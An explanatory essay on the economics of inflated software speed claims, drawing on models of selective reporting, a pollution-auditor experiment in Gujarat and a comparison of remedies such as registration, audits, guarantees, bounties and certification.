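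*Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) models what happens when buyers do know. It covers trials of drugs and other treatments, in which a researcher wants approval and an evaluator decides whether to give it. In one version of the model, the researcher secretly runs a trial at two sites and reports only the better result.

The same model fits a vendor with two workloads. Suppose the product has a 50 percent chance of being truly faster on each. A test of a workload gives one point if the product is truly faster on it and, independently, has a 50 percent chance of adding a point by luck. The buyer sees one score and estimates the share of the two workloads on which the product is truly faster.

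| Score | Chance with one test | Buyer's estimate | Chance with the better of two tests | Buyer's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 75% | 44% | 71% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 38% |
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 6% | 0% |

When the vendor can choose which test result to report, top scores become much more common and every score is worth less to the buyer. Suppose a buyer needs an estimate of at least 73 percent to justify switching. With one test, this buyer purchases after a top score. If the vendor reports the better of two results, no score is good enough, so the vendor loses every sale and the buyer misses some good products. Di Tillio and colleagues call this a credibility crisis. Both sides would gain from a strict procedure that prevented the vendor from choosing.

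Selective reporting can sometimes help the buyer. A buyer who needs only 60 percent does better on average when the vendor reports the better of two tests, because a top score is still convincing and comes up more often. This depends on the buyer knowing that there were exactly two tests, and buyers don't know how many tests a coding agent ran.

A vendor can also get a good result by choosing the workload in advance. Di Tillio and colleagues cite Allcott's research on 111 US trials of an energy-saving programme. The first trials tended to take place where the programme worked best, and its effect declined at later sites. The trials covered more than 8 million people, but a large sample could not correct the bias from the choice of sites.

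Laboratory experiments suggest that real buyers are less careful than the ones in these models. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people played a simple game in which a sender could reveal private information or stay silent. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. A company that buys a database every five years gets very little such feedback.

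Degan, Li and Xie (2019) ran an experiment on choosing a favourable sample, based on related work by Di Tillio and his co-authors. The people playing researchers behaved much as predicted, but the evaluators did not. In theory, being able to manipulate the sample sometimes leaves researchers worse off, because evaluators stop believing them. In the experiment, researchers always benefited. If software buyers behave the same way, vendors cannot be expected to give up selective reporting to protect their credibility.

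### When inflating a claim pays

A seller who cares only about money will inflate a claim if

G > d × L

where G is the gain from the inflated claim, d is the chance of detection and L is the loss if someone detects it. The loss includes refunds, legal penalties and future sales. If the gain is $500,000 and the loss is $2 million, the chance of detection must exceed 25 percent to make honesty the better choice.

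Random audits can make detection likely enough to deter inflated claims without checking every claim. If audits catch 80 percent of the inflated claims they examine, they would have to cover just over 31 percent of all claims. But even certain detection would not deter a seller who stood to gain $500,000 if the only loss were $10,000, the TPC's highest listed fine.

Audit errors also cost honest sellers money. If an audit wrongly fails 5 percent of true claims, an honest seller's expected loss is about $31,000 per claim. The auditor could reduce that loss to about $2,000 by requiring a second, independent failure before imposing any penalty. More inflated claims would then escape penalty, so the auditor would have to check 39 percent of claims.

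If the expected penalty for a false claim is larger than the gain, even developers who do not know whether their number is true are better off checking their agent's report before they publish it.

Random audits deter sellers much less effectively when they have little to lose. A start-up that owns $300,000 cannot lose $2 million, so even the certainty of being caught would not deter it from making a false claim to gain $500,000. An anonymous developer can abandon a discredited account and open another. Auditing such sellers would still help buyers, because checking 100 of their claims at random would show what share of all their claims are true, to within about 10 percentage points. Buyers could then use that figure as their initial estimate of how likely any one claim is to be true.

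Buyers have to influence a short-lived seller before it disappears. They can hold back most of the price until the product passes a test, which removes most of the seller's gain from a false claim. They can also buy through a company that expects to stay in business. Akerlof noted that merchants who can identify and guarantee good cars can profit from the gap between what sellers would accept and what buyers would pay. An online software marketplace could do the same by testing products, guaranteeing the results and charging for the service.

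### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

An audit helps only if the auditor tells the truth, and auditors usually depend for work on the companies they audit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a way to change that in the Indian state of Gujarat, which required certain factories to submit a pollution audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

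The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and included all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned about half to a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, then about $900, which was enough to cover a proper audit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
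4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other factories kept the old system and reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average. A full audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the sample, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors probably did not take all the readings they reported.

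Near the end of the experiment, engineers re-checked factories under both systems. Under the old one, auditors reported that 93 percent of factories met the limit for fine particles in smoke. The engineers found that 59 percent exceeded it. Many of the false reports were just good enough to pass:

| | Auditors' readings just under the limit | Engineers' readings just under the limit |
|---|---|---|
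| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

"Just under" means 75 to 100 percent of the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as legal. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring better auditors.

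The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, for whom the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts together, so they could not tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but they had not randomised its timing. They also followed the system for only two years and warned that auditors and re-checkers might eventually collude. They put the cost at about $1,300 per factory and very tentatively estimated the benefit at $7,300.

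### How much of this applies to software

The conflict of interest is the same when a software vendor chooses and pays the laboratory that tests its product. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited company hired its auditor directly. Qualifications alone did not solve the problem in Gujarat, where auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, and could lose that certificate for a false report. The TPC also certifies its auditors, which helps ensure they are competent but does not make them financially independent of the vendor.

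Audits should be easier to repeat for software than for factory emissions. Emissions change from day to day, so two honest auditors can get different readings. An auditor can rerun an archived program on the same machine and workload months later, with only timing noise to allow for. At the earlier figure of $3,240 per audit, auditing 100 claims and repeating 20 of the audits would cost a fund $388,800, or about $3,900 per claim.

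Choosing what to measure would be harder for software. Gujarat had legal limits and standard methods for each pollutant, but a software auditor also needs a workload that represents customers' use. If the workload is badly chosen, even an honest auditor's accurate measurements would give a misleading speedup. Auditors also need time to learn complicated products, so Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors in such fields might stay with a client for longer than a year, which would save money but give the auditor and client more time to become friendly.

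The biggest difference between Gujarat's factory audits and a voluntary software scheme is legal power. Gujarat's regulator could close a factory that failed to submit an audit, yet about 30 percent of the factories in the study submitted none in a given year. The researchers saw signs that especially dirty factories were avoiding the audit under the old system. Software companies would be free to stay out of a voluntary scheme, and those with the most inflated claims have the most reason to do so. A large buyer or an online marketplace could give them a reason to join by ignoring speed claims from companies that have not.

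### Six remedies compared

The market for speed claims could borrow remedies from science, retail and regulation, but little direct evidence supports most of them. *The Crisis and Economics of Science* describes the same problem in science, where considerable resources had gone into reforms that lacked rigorous evaluation.

| Remedy | Cost to an honest seller | How a dishonest seller gets around it | Main support |
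|---|---|---|---|
| Registering the test before running it | An hour or so | Trying the test privately first | Theory and practice in science |
| Publishing all runs | Low if the logs exist | Running some tests elsewhere | Disclosure theory |
| Audit trail for a leaderboard | A share of a costly review | Moving to an unaudited benchmark | Faults found in existing leaderboards |
| Money-back guarantee | Refunds after mistaken test results | Closing the company | Theory and common use in retail |
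| Bounty for refutations | Running the scheme | Defining a refutation too narrowly | Mostly argument |
| Certification | About $3,900 per claim in the example above | Choosing a lenient auditor | The Gujarat experiment |

**Registration** means recording the exact program, baseline, workload and method before the test. It works less well for software than for drug trials because a software company can run a benchmark in minutes and register it afterwards, whereas a drug company cannot easily run a whole trial in secret first. The seller should therefore register only the program, and someone else should then draw the workload at random. Economists were still debating the merits of such plans when Di Tillio and colleagues wrote their paper.

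**Publishing all runs** reveals the number of attempts, which buyers need to discount the best result. An agent may produce thousands of runs, so the seller should publish a short summary along with the full files. Buyers cannot confirm that the record is complete unless the tests ran on somebody else's machines. Publication would still expose sellers who omit results carelessly, and sellers who omit them deliberately would have to keep a second, hidden set of tests.

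Ganhotra wants every leaderboard score published with an audit trail that includes what reviewers removed from the benchmark and how much uncertainty remains. He would apply the same rule to companies' private benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, for example, it reported 73.1 percent on an internal coding test, up from 68.5 percent for the previous model, but did not describe the test's contents or how it was vetted.

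The evidence trail behind a score has to be prominent. OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged possible memorisation in footnotes to their scores, and Ganhotra complains that they kept reporting the scores. Producing the trail also takes a lot of work. OpenAI had five engineers review each suspicious task in SWE-Bench Pro. If each engineer spent half an hour per task, the roughly 220 broken tasks alone would have needed about 550 hours. But every company on the leaderboard can use the same review, so the work per score can be small.

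A money-back guarantee costs a dishonest seller more than an honest one. Suppose a licence costs $80,000, and the buyer gets a refund if the product fails a test that passes 90 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones. On average, the honest seller keeps $72,000 and the dishonest one $16,000. If each sale costs the seller $20,000 in staff time, the dishonest seller loses money. The guarantee doesn't work if buyers never run the test or the seller has gone out of business.

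**Bounties** pay outsiders to find false claims. Van Helmont, a seventeenth-century physician, proposed something similar in a dispute over bloodletting, according to Di Tillio and colleagues. He and his opponents would each treat half of a group of several hundred patients, divided by lot. Each side would stake 300 florins, and the side with fewer funerals would win the money. There is no sign that the contest took place.

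Suppose a software company offers $20,000 for a refutation, and looking for one takes an expert two days, worth $3,000. The search is worthwhile if it has more than a 15 percent chance of success. Experts would examine unknown sellers, whose claims are false 47 percent of the time in the first example, and ignore those whose claims are false only 9 percent of the time. The prize alone would not deter a seller who expects to gain $500,000, but it would raise the chance of detection. The company should not judge the entries itself. Agents could flood the judge with worthless refutations, so each entrant might have to pay a small deposit.

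The evidence is strongest for **certification** by auditors who do not depend on the seller. A certificate should report the measured speedup with its uncertainty interval. If it gives only a threshold, such as "at least 1.5 times faster", sellers and lenient auditors will aim for results just above 1.5, as Gujarat's auditors reported pollution just below the limit.

For most sellers, publishing all runs and offering a refund would be a sensible start, because both put little burden on a seller whose claim is true. Certification makes more sense for expensive products and for claims that many buyers rely on. Registration adds little unless someone other than the seller chooses the workload.

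### Do disclosure rules favour large vendors?

A $3,900 audit is negligible for a company with $100 million in annual revenue, but it is 3.9 percent of revenue for one with $100,000. Large companies also have lawyers to interpret the rules and staff to sit on the committees that write them. Akerlof warned that institutions created to deal with uncertain quality can lead to concentrations of power, which cause harm of their own.

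However, the current market already favours large vendors, because buyers who cannot check a claim rely on the seller's name. Suppose buyers believe an established company's claims 91 percent of the time and an unknown start-up's 53 percent of the time. If both pass the independent test described earlier, the established company's figure rises by 7 points, to 98 percent, and the start-up's by 30, to 83 percent. For a speedup worth $100,000 to the customer, the test adds about $7,000 to what the established company can charge and about $30,000 to what the start-up can. An honest start-up may therefore gain more from an affordable audit than its established competitor.

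A duty to publish all runs could also be harder on large vendors than on start-ups. Large vendors can afford to try hundreds of benchmarks and advertise the best results, while a start-up that has run three tests has little to publish. Free projects with nothing to sell could be exempt, although a company might then make exaggerated claims through a free version of its product.

The objection is stronger against compulsory certification. Fees could rise with revenue, but the companies that paid the most into the central fund would probably expect a say in the choice of workloads. Buyers could avoid this by paying for the fund themselves and choosing the workloads from their own logs.
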